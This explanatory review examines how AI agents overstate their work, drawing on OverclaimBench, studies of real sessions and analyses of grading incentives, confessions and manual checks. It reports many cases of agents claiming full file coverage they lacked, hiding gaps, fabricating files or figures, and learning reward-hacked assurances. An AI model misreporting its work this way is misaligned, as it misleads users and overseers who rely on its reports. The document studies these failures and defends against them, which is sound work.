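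The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports, or 37.24%. Of those, 62 contained one such claim and 100 contained two or more. This is a rate per report, and a report makes several claims. The 409 reports later used to test FaithDetector, the researchers' automatic checker, each had about six claims that they could judge faithful or unfaithful. The count includes trivial errors as well as serious ones.

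Yang and colleagues caution that the figure describes their sample and is not an estimate for the whole collection. They took one report per session, so a report from a session with many reports was less likely to be selected. Claims they could not settle don't count as unfaithful, so the figure may be too low.

The cost of a false claim is easiest to see once a user has challenged it. Across the sessions in which they could trace what happened next, dealing with the problem took this much further activity:

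| | Average | Median | Exceeded in one case in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | about 86 |
| Recorded time | 12.71 minutes | 5.57 minutes | 32.31 minutes |

The typical case was fairly quick, but a minority of long ones raised the averages. The recorded time covers the agent's responses and tool calls. It leaves out the gaps before the user's next message, when the user may have been reading, testing or doing something else, so it doesn't measure the user's labor. It does include time spent finishing or repairing the work, some of which would have been necessary even after an honest report. For example, the merged code had to reach the contributor's copy of the project in any case.

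Yang and colleagues also labeled 40.28% of the user messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Without the first complaints, the share was still 30.71%. The two groups of sessions were not matched, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been with broken software rather than with the agent's report about it.

Claims caused these problems only when someone caught them. If the user had not looked at the pull request again, "Done" would have caused no problems during the session, but the contributor would still have been waiting for the changes.

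### The 40-file report

The engineer's table contains several of these problems. "40 of 40 files reviewed" is the most common subtype of overstated success, because it reports the job as complete when the agent never opened nine of the files. It also misreports the agent's actions, and Yang and colleagues' scheme allows a claim to have both labels. The row overstates real work, since the agent did open 31 files. But if the agent had added a line for each file, a line such as "file 37: reviewed, no issues" for one of the nine unopened files would be a fabrication.

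The count of "3 issues" is correct for the files the agent opened. It becomes an overstatement only if the engineer reads it as the total for all 40 files, and the first row makes that reading more likely.

"None critical" most resembles the "All clean" report, which misstated the outcome of a check. The log doesn't establish the verdict even for the 31 files the agent opened, because there is no rule for what counts as critical.

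Nothing supports the 94% figure, so it is the only clear fabrication in the table, whether or not it was intentional.

Yang and colleagues' categories classify statements, so they don't cover omissions. If the agent had reported only "3 issues" and "none critical", a reader who checked only those two claims could miss the nine unread files.

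## How often agents' reports mislead

Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports they sampled, but those reports covered jobs of every kind, both finished and unfinished. Someone who receives a report that reads "done" needs to know how agents describe work they left incomplete. Measuring this requires jobs with a fixed list of parts and a log of which parts the agent did. Smyth and colleagues designed their file-review test, OverclaimBench, for this purpose.

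### Five file reviews

Three of the reviews involve code. The agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), reviews the configuration of a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files), or decides whether payments software is ready for release (221 files). The other two involve text. The agent checks 240 mathematical proofs or turns 519 documents about a software team's outstanding work into a plan. The prompts put no pressure on the agent and include a request to explain how it chose the scope of its review.

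All five jobs are feasible for the eight commercial models tested. Even the largest collection fills only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

The researchers planted 15 defects across the five collections, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Before the test, they confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and did not report it once they had repaired it.

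The eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line programs, and four models with downloadable weights ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each review 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

Software measured coverage by searching the tool results for lines that occur in only one file. One such line was enough to count that file as touched, but seeing only the file's name didn't count. Only runs with untouched files went to a model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which compared the agent's final message and any saved report with the list of those files. It labeled the run "admission" if the agent disclosed the gap, "omission" if it did not, and "overclaim" if the agent claimed to have read files it never touched.

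| Verdict | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 366 | 32.1% | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Admission | 152 | 13.3% | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Omission | 213 | 18.7% | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Overclaim | 409 | 35.9% | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed full coverage, in 27.5% it did not disclose the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups, which make up 80.4% of incomplete runs, misleading.

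In one of the more extreme cases, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Other overclaims were closer to the engineer's case. Claude Fable 5, for example, touched 78 of the 100 infrastructure files and wrote, "I read all ~100 files across every stack." Agents overclaimed about equally often whether they had read under 10% of the text or almost all of it.

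A report can mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments software. This was true, but a model can compile a file without reading it, and GPT-5.6-terra never saw the contents of 85 of the files. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 read 74 of the proofs line by line, reported that number, and called a group of 113 unread proofs "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

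Every model misled in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The three GPT-5.6 models together misled in 93.6% of theirs. The ranking depends heavily on whether omissions count as misleading. Grok-4.6 misled in about three quarters of its incomplete runs, nearly always by omission, and overclaimed in only 9.8%. Opus 5 misled only by overclaiming, so its rate stays at 59.0% when omissions are excluded.

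### Missed defects

Agents that overclaimed missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Unread text is enough to explain most of these misses, so the false claim doesn't cause them. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

Agents that admitted a gap in coverage missed the most defects, 76.8%. They too had left files unread, and many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were especially hard to spot. But these reports didn't mislead anyone about coverage. If the engineer's agent reports "31 of 40 files reviewed, 3 issues", the engineer knows that a fourth issue could be in the other nine files and can open them. If it reports "40 of 40", the agent appears to have looked for a fourth issue in every file and found none.

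An agent's admission that it left files unread doesn't cover what it missed in the files it did read, though. In one infrastructure review, Fable 5 touched 85 files, including the one with the disabled fraud alarm, but didn't mention the alarm. It did tell the user that it had only swept the monitoring files, so a careful user would have known to check them.

Even runs that touched every file missed almost a third of the defects. When the researchers gave a model one defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified that every step was justified. As an interpretation, Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given.

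### Delegating the reading

An agent can hand parts of a job to subagents, separate model sessions that report back to it. This seems a natural remedy for unread files, and Smyth and colleagues tested it in another 1,200 runs. Three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models did the same five reviews. They were told to use subagents in half the runs and not to in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
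|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports | 276 | 183 |
| Admissions | 66 | 12 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation made the reviews better, and a user would receive a misleading report less often because more of the reviews were complete. But when a review was incomplete, the agent was less likely to disclose it. Omissions caused this increase in the rate of nondisclosure, since overclaims fell from 60.5% to 50.3% of incomplete reviews. The increase came from the Claude models, because the GPT-5.6 models disclosed very few gaps in either condition.

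This doesn't prove that delegation makes an agent less honest. The reviews that stayed incomplete with subagents may have had small gaps that the main agent had no sign of, whereas an agent working alone has made every tool call itself. A main agent that relies on its subagents' reports can also pass on their overclaims. Smyth and colleagues point out that Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5 that the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them.

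### Objections to the design

Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the reviews demanding, with large nested collections and evidence spread over several files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They note that real codebases have these features too, but warn against applying their rates to all agent work. The 67.9% figure comes from only five reviews, all long and tedious. The difficulty of the reviews seems to matter less for the finding on disclosure, because an agent can still say which files it skipped in a hard review. Agents did so in about a fifth of the incomplete runs.

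The researchers also refined the scenarios by trying them on Claude Opus, and they concede that this may have biased the results against that model or its maker. Opus 5 still had the lowest misleading rate, so any such bias can't explain the other models' higher rates.

Relying on a model judge is another possible weakness. The researchers collected eight verdicts on each of the 774 incomplete runs, and all eight agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a run was an overclaim or an omission, which doesn't affect the 80.4%. The judge is consistent, but it could be making the same mistakes every time, and only a comparison with human verdicts would reveal that.

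Human verdicts on whether a report misleads can be uncertain too. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, and its author confirmed 13 of 15 suspected overclaims. One confirmed message began by stating that both functions were implemented, then reported that the agent's own tests were failing. The author at first confirmed another message too, but reversed that verdict on rereading because the message opened by admitting that the functions were not implemented.

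Selective reading can be the right way to do a review, such as when a reviewer searches 221 files for a risky pattern. Smyth and colleagues say this is why they count a file as touched if the agent read even one line of it, and why they don't count an agent as misleading if it discloses its method. The one-line rule is lenient. GPT-5.6-sol stated that it had read all 240 proofs when only 57% of the text had reached it, and the run still counted as "all files touched".

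The objection is stronger against the omission category. In one security audit, GPT-5.6-terra read all four files that contained defects, listed the areas it had covered, and never claimed to have read every file. Some users would find that description of its coverage adequate, even though it left 25 files unread. A reader who thinks the category is too strict can use the overclaims alone, which still make up more than half of the incomplete runs.

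The researchers add that models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested, which would mean the true rates are higher. The researchers are keeping the files and code private to prevent future models from training on them, so outsiders need approval to repeat the exact test.

### Evidence from other settings

Studying real sessions avoids the problem of artificial tasks, but researchers have to find the false reports. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes of what they call misalignment, in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. The data don't include false reports that nobody challenged.

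From February 2025 to April 2026, episodes became less frequent per user message, while the share involving false reports grew. That share can grow even if false reports become less common. If 20 of 100 episodes involve false reports one month and 15 of 60 do in a later month, the share rises from 20% to 25% although fewer episodes involve false reports.

The growth may also partly reflect a shift toward command-line sessions, which made up more of the later data. The share was higher in those sessions (26.66%) than in code editors (20.36%). The rise was not statistically significant within either kind of session alone.

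Advani looked for false success in existing tests, where software checks whether the agent reached the required final state. In one collection of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, the agent failed 1,730 times and ended 616 of those failures by claiming success. For example, an airline agent might confirm a refund that isn't recorded in the database. False success made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also inspect and change the system. Independent checking may discourage false claims, but Advani cautions that telecom was the only domain with this arrangement and had just 15 cases of false success.

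In a second collection, where agents operate personal apps, Advani found that agents reported success in 75.8% of failed runs. The figure comes from 1,879 runs by older models such as GPT-4o. Advani had excluded runs that recorded no status, as well as two of the four agent designs because they always recorded success on finishing.

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken or missing, or the file was irrelevant or didn't exist. When agents could not open the file they needed, they failed to mention this in 62.5% of cases on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 27.5% to 97.5%. When asked to download and analyze a file that didn't exist, agents fabricated one and presented it as real in 45% of cases. The researchers count a report as deceptive if it makes the work look more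 successful than it was, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

Guo and colleagues also found that agents were more likely to conceal failures when they had to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice. When the format requirement was removed, the share of GLM-4.5's answers that didn't report a failure fell from 87.5% to 52.5%, and two other models improved as well. Telling agents not to guess and to report anomalies also helped, but 25% to 50% of the same three models' answers were still deceptive.

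How often agents' reports mislead depends a good deal on the wording of the task and the kind of failure. Sethi and colleagues gave agents tools that returned unusable values. The agents reported a value they didn't have, or invented an excuse, in 10% to 25% of cases depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that gave the agent a way to flag the failure cut this rate roughly tenfold.

In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied web-search agents using a collection of 215 questions whose answers must meet at least three separate conditions. They used a model to check whether the agent's search results supported each condition. In their illustration, an agent gives the singer Drake as its answer, although the results confirm only one of four conditions and contradict another. Among agents trained for search, the share of answers with at least one unsupported condition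 ranged from 52.1% to 94.9%.

The best agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 19.1% of the questions correctly but without fully checking its answers. Ko and colleagues measure whether an agent gathered enough evidence before answering, so an agent can fail their test without making any false statement about its work.

### Percentages of different things

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Result |
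|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reports that claimed full coverage or left a gap undisclosed | Reviews with an untouched file | 80.4% |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes in which the agent misreported its work | Problems that a developer raised | 22.58% |
| Advani | Closing messages that claimed success | Failed customer-service runs | 36% |
| Guo and colleagues | Answers that did not mention the unreadable file | Tasks with a broken file reader | 62.5% |
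| Ko and colleagues | Answers with an unsupported condition | All questions | 52.1% for the best agent |

The last column is a poor basis for ranking these settings. Advani's 616 false successes are 36% of failures but only about 6% of all runs, because most runs succeeded. Smyth and colleagues' misleading reports are 80.4% of incomplete reviews and 54.6% of all reviews. Their rate is therefore about twice Advani's as a share of failed or incomplete work, but about nine times Advani's as a share of all work. The studies also differ in what they count, since Advani requires a positive claim of success, while Guo and colleagues count silence about a failure.

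The engineer has a report that claims completion and needs to know what share of such claims are false, which none of these percentages quite measures. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long cases pursued on behalf of patients, 233 of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome.

OverclaimBench allows a rough estimate of the same figure. Its 409 overclaims would be more than half of all claims of full coverage even if the agent had also claimed full coverage in all 366 runs that touched every file. The share should be lower for tasks that agents usually finish than for reviews as demanding as these.

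Agents' reports of failure or partial completion seem much safer to believe than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

### Newer models

OverclaimBench predates the latest models, and most results on those models don't measure how often their reports are false. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That drop is encouraging. Astra also scored 0.0% on a test that tempts models to cheat on hard problems, but the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer, does not find it encouraging when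 specific kinds of misbehavior fall from a high rate to about zero in this way.

A good score on one honesty test may not carry over to another. *AgentDecept* (2026) puts agents under pressure and uses a model judge to look for deception. The judge found few cases for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 misled in 59.0% of its incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's documentation gives Fable 5 a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, however, 40 of Fable 5's 100 reports were misleading.

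*Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on open research problems, provides the most direct evidence on newer models. It reports between 1 and 12 false claims of completed work per model. New releases are not always more honest than earlier ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often complies with instructions to assert something it knows to be false.

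## Why training produces overstated reports, and attempts to correct it

Training can reward an agent for reporting "40 of 40" after opening 31 files, even though developers don't want it to. During pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then make the model useful through post-training, often by scoring its answers and making high-scoring behavior more likely.

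Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to some false statements even if all the training text is true. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, for example, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Post-training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know something, but only if the scoring rewards the admission.

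### What the grader sees

Suppose a developer trains an agent on file reviews like the engineer's. The agent attempts each review several times and ends each attempt with a report. A person or a program scores each report, and the training software makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts.

If the grader reads only the report, an agent that opened 31 of 40 files can earn the same score as one that opened all 40 by submitting the same table. If it instead reports "31 of 40 files reviewed", it may well earn less. After many rounds of training, the agent will tend to write "40 of 40" whether or not it has opened all the files, even if it never plans to deceive anyone.

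Smyth and colleagues point out that training often gives a whole attempt a single score. A false sentence in an otherwise good attempt then becomes more likely along with the good work around it. Developers can score each step separately, but letting the grader read the log doesn't accomplish this by itself, because the grader could read the entire log and still return a single score.

### When a false claim pays

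Suppose an agent earns 10 points for a report the grader accepts as complete and 4 for honestly reporting that it opened 31 of 40 files. Opening the last nine files takes effort equivalent to losing 3 points. If the agent falsely claims to have opened them, there is a probability p that the grader catches this and gives it 0 points.

| What the agent does | Expected points | p = 10% | p = 40% | p = 70% |
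|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the nine files and reports 40 | 10 − 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reports 40 without opening them | 10 × (1 − p) | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Reports 31 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The false claim scores more than finishing the job if p is below 30%, and more than admitting the gap if p is below 60%. When p is 40%, the agent does best by opening the files and finishing the job. But if it can't open them, the false claim is again the best option, scoring 6 points against 4 for admitting the gap.

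More generally, let R be the reward for an accepted report, c the effort of finishing the work, measured in points, A the reward for admitting the gap, p the chance that the grader catches a false claim, and L the extra penalty if it does. A false claim earns (1 − p)R − pL on average. This is more than finishing earns when p < c/(R + L), and more than admitting the gap earns when p < (R − A)/(R + L). A penalty of 10 points would halve both thresholds in the example, to 15% and 30%.

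Real training rarely penalizes effort explicitly, but an agent may have a limited number of tool calls or a limit on how much text it can use. As a job gets longer, c rises, while the false claim still takes one sentence. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as a reason agents overclaim on tedious work, and note that METR found cheating concentrated on its hardest tasks.

Halstead and Westover describe a user who asks a model to follow a particular procedure in its reasoning, which the grader can't see. Other things being equal, the grader will prefer an answer that claims to have followed the procedure. But if the answer is wrong, admitting to a shortcut would probably reduce the penalty, so a false claim helps the model mainly when the shortcut leads to the same answer as the procedure. They found that OpenAI's o3-mini lied more about its reasoning in a factoring task when a comment in the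 prompt revealed that the number was prime. By the same logic, an agent gains most from skipping files that are probably harmless.

### Evidence from human ratings

People who rate text seem to reward a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of online workers to rate the quality of model outputs and another to mark specific errors. Quality scores fell most when the model refused to answer, and much less when it made factual errors.

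The researchers then had models write in a cautious or an authoritative tone, and compared the workers' error marks with their own. The workers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive text. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so this figure alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores. The models are now several generations old.

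Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effects of training small models on scores designed to imitate human ratings. The models answered questions about a long story and wrote short programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

People approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the models' outputs after training, depending on the setup, but the outputs were hardly more correct. In one of the two story setups, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

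Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll identify serious problems with this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The automatic grader didn't see the story. When they gave both the model and the grader the full story, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people.

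This makes the original result weak evidence about ordinary training, though the result fits the argument about what graders see. A grader without the story can judge only how convincing an answer sounds, much as a grader without the log can judge only how complete a review sounds. The rerun can't show how much the grader's access mattered, because it also gave the model the full story.

Automatic graders can reward assurances too. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that predicted the results of tool calls learned to add assurances of success. Its scores from a model judge rose, but its predictions didn't improve. In another project, SALMON, an assistant began describing its own answers to the grader as helpful or perfect, and the developers added a rule against it. Some graders are harder to exploit. In a test that Yang and colleagues cite, a fixed persuasive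 answer with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) also acknowledges that reasoning models may learn to lie about finishing a task because doing so earns reward in training.

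### No credit for "I don't know"

Many standard tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which scores attempts to fix real software problems by whether the code passes its tests. The tenth benchmark could give partial credit, but judging by its scoring guide, an admission of ignorance might still score lower than an answer of fair quality that contains invented facts.

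Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few honesty tests won't change much while the main tests developers compete on reward guessing. Giving models access to search doesn't remove the problem either, because when a search finds nothing, the model can still score only by guessing.

### Two explanations

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations of how training could produce overclaims. One is specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the developers' measure without doing what they wanted. If so, agents made false claims during training, graders accepted some of them, and the claims became more common as a result.

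The other is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one on the training tasks but not on others. Perhaps the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did the work they reported. "Finish the job" and "report that the job is finished" would then have earned identical scores, so training would not have favored the first. The difference would show up only later, on a job so tedious that the agent stopped early but still reported it finished.

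Training records could help to distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. If the records contain false claims that received high scores, that points to specification gaming. If nearly every claim in them is true, goal misgeneralization becomes more plausible.

Developers could also train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with one copy's grader reading the log as well as the report and the other's reading only the report. If specification gaming is the cause, the first copy should overclaim less. If the training tasks never produce a false claim for the grader to catch, access to the log will make no difference. Developers would then need to add longer or harder tasks on which some agents stop early. Smyth and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results fit either explanation.

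OpenAI's account of o3 supports specification gaming, at least for that model. OpenAI has also published an excerpt in which a model reasons about how to maximize its reward and pass. The excerpt shows that a model can pay attention to its grade, but not that graders had rewarded it for false reports. Both explanations could apply to the same model on different kinds of tasks.

### What developers ask for and measure

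Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to be honest about what they did and didn't do, how confident they are, and any mistakes they made. It also tells them not to deliver weaker work while pretending otherwise. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to mislead users by lying or by deliberately withholding information that would change the user's understanding. An agent that knows it skipped nine files would break both sets of rules by reporting "40 of 40".

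System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and known problems, have also begun to include measures of false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic. A low rate of false reports can be hard to interpret because it may cover many jobs that the agent finished, leaving no incomplete work to disclose.

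### Rewarding an admission of failure

Increasing the reward for honesty can discourage false claims, but it can also discourage finishing the work. In the worked example, if admitting the gap earned 8 points instead of 4, a false claim would have a higher expected reward only if the grader caught fewer than 20% of false claims. But the admission would also earn more than finishing the job, which earns 7, so the agent would learn to stop after opening 31 files and report that accurately.

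According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI addressed o3's false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for honestly admitting failure. Because the tasks couldn't be completed, this training avoids rewarding models for giving up too early.

OpenAI reports a large improvement on one related test, in which it removed the images from a set of image-based questions. The older o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

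The improvement did not carry over to long file reviews, where the later GPT-5.6 models claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. This is possibly because a model has nothing to work on when an image is missing, while an agent that has opened 31 of 40 files has plenty to report. A model could learn to admit that an image is missing without learning to mention the files it didn't open.

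Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction will be enough, because the pressure to appear finished is present throughout post-training. They cite a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more broadly. Standard safety training removed the broader misbehavior in chat-like tests but not when the models worked as agents.

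### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty without changing the reward for the main answer. After answering, the model receives another message requesting a confession. In the confession, it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

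A separate grader scores only the confession, for honesty and completeness, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. An agent trained this way could keep its 10 points for reporting "40 of 40" and earn more by confessing that it had skipped nine files.

The agent might also learn to fool the second grader, which scores its confession, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the first grader, so that cheating earns more reward on average. The model might also have a 50% chance of fooling the second grader, but to confess, it only has to show how it cheated, which is easy to do and easy to check. If an honest confession convinces the second grader more than half the time, it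 earns more reward on average than a dishonest one.

OpenAI tested this idea on writing tasks that required a set number of words in each sentence. The judge was a weak model that was bad at counting, and the model being trained learned to put labels such as "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the judge missed more of the wrong answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, but these became more accurate, until they disclosed nearly all of the model's failures.

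Much like "40 of 40", each of those labels gives the reader a number that looks like the result of a count. The grader accepted the number because checking it was harder than reading it.

OpenAI also tried the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tests designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this rate over all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of violations it didn't confess must be higher.

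Most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake that the model hadn't noticed. This limits how much confessions can help the engineer, because an agent that lost count of its files without noticing wouldn't report the error.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report a definite failure and less likely to write that it was unsure. The trained model may have become more honest, or it may just have checked its work more thoroughly. Either would be useful, but only greater honesty would suggest that the method can overcome a motive to conceal.

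A confession also leaves the original report unchanged. The engineer would still receive a table showing "40 of 40", and would learn about the nine files only if someone requested the confession and read it.

### Putting a price on confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of ordinary tests so that it no longer rewards guessing. Each question would include a confidence threshold t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

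If the model's chance of being right is c, its average score for answering is c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when c is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Answering then gains 0.5 points on average if the model has a 95% chance of being right, but loses 1 point on average if the chance is 80%.

Stating the threshold in the question lets the model adjust to it. Testers can then raise the threshold and check whether the model answers fewer questions and makes fewer mistakes. Kalai and colleagues propose this but do not report training a model with it.

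Developers can instead have the model state a probability and penalize the squared difference between that number and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average penalty is lowest when the model states its true chance of being right. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70%, and about 0.27 if it states 94%.

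These methods work only if someone eventually finds out whether the answer was right. Nobody could score the engineer's "confidence 94%", because the table doesn't show which claim it applies to. Confidence scores also make little sense for the number of files opened, which an agent can count in its log. They are better suited to conclusions the agent can't check in the log, such as whether the unopened files contain a critical fault.

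### Scoring the report separately from the work

Yang and colleagues suggest giving an agent one score for its work and another for its report. An agent that reviewed 31 files would get the same work score however it described the review. Its report score would depend on whether the description matched the log.

They also propose a test of such a scoring system, in which graders compare an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report of exactly the same work. For the engineer's review, the three reports might read as follows:

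| Report | Text |
|---|---|
| Overstated | "I reviewed all 40 files and found the 3 issues listed below." |
| Faithful | "I opened 31 of the 40 files and found the 3 issues listed below. I did not open the other nine, which I also list." |
| Over-hedged | "I looked at some of the files. There may be issues, but I can't be certain of anything." |

All three should get the same work score, and the faithful one should get the highest report score. A report score that only subtracts points for false claims would not rank the faithful report above the over-hedged one, because neither contains any. A blank page would also lose no points, so training on such a score could teach agents to leave things out.

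Over-hedging makes the reader repeat the agent's work. After the over-hedged report, the engineer has to open all 40 files, rather than the nine left after the faithful report, and find the three issues the agent had already found.

The report score therefore has to reward supported statements as well as penalize false ones. Suppose each useful, supported statement adds 1 point and each false one subtracts 2. The faithful report scores 3, with one point each for the number of files opened, the description of the three issues, and the list of unopened files. The over-hedged report scores 0. The overstated report scores −1, with 1 point added for the issues and 2 subtracted for the false count.

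A correction can flag the false part of a report and keep the rest. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent claimed to have added seven new tooltips but had failed to attach the one for the chart button. The best correction would have flagged the chart button and kept the other six locations. Withdrawing the whole claim would have removed the error but also hidden real progress.

Yang and colleagues have not tested whether training on separate scores would make reports more accurate. They warn that agents might learn to evade an automatic checker, and that more faithful reporting could mean less progress on the task.

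## Checking a report by hand

Better training may eventually make agents' reports more accurate, but an engineer who has to approve a release today still needs to check the table. Anyone with access to the log can do this by comparing the two. Yang and colleagues recommend doing so routinely, not only when something looks suspicious. A false claim that the first reader misses may never be checked again, because whoever continues the work will probably read the report and not the log.

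### The procedure

1. Split the report into claims that could be true or false separately.
2. Mark the claims on which a decision depends.
3. For each marked claim, name the record that would settle it.
4. Find that record and confirm that it concerns the same object, version and conditions as the claim.
5. Reread the original request and look for work that the report never mentions.
6. Accept each claim, send the work back, or check further.

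The four entries in the engineer's table contain more than four claims. "40 of 40 files reviewed" means that the folder holds 40 files and the agent reviewed them all. "3 issues" means that three faults exist and implies there are no others.

To decide whether to release, the engineer most needs to know whether the agent read every file and whether any fault is serious. The exact number of faults matters less, as long as the engineer has the list and can fix them. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent made a counting error, but its comparison of directories was still usable.

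A list of the files whose text reached the agent would settle the coverage claim. To check "none critical", the engineer needs the text of each fault and a rule for what counts as critical. If the engineer can't think of any record that would settle a claim, as with the 94% figure, that claim should play no part in the decision.

It helps to decide which record would expose a mistake before looking at the log, because people often run checks that could not have exposed it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks and a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. One task was to total a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance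 should then be zero.

Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, although in 65 cases they did more than run the required tests. In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, participants didn't recognize the defect even though they had produced output that exposed it. Writing down the expected result beforehand would probably prevent some of these misses.

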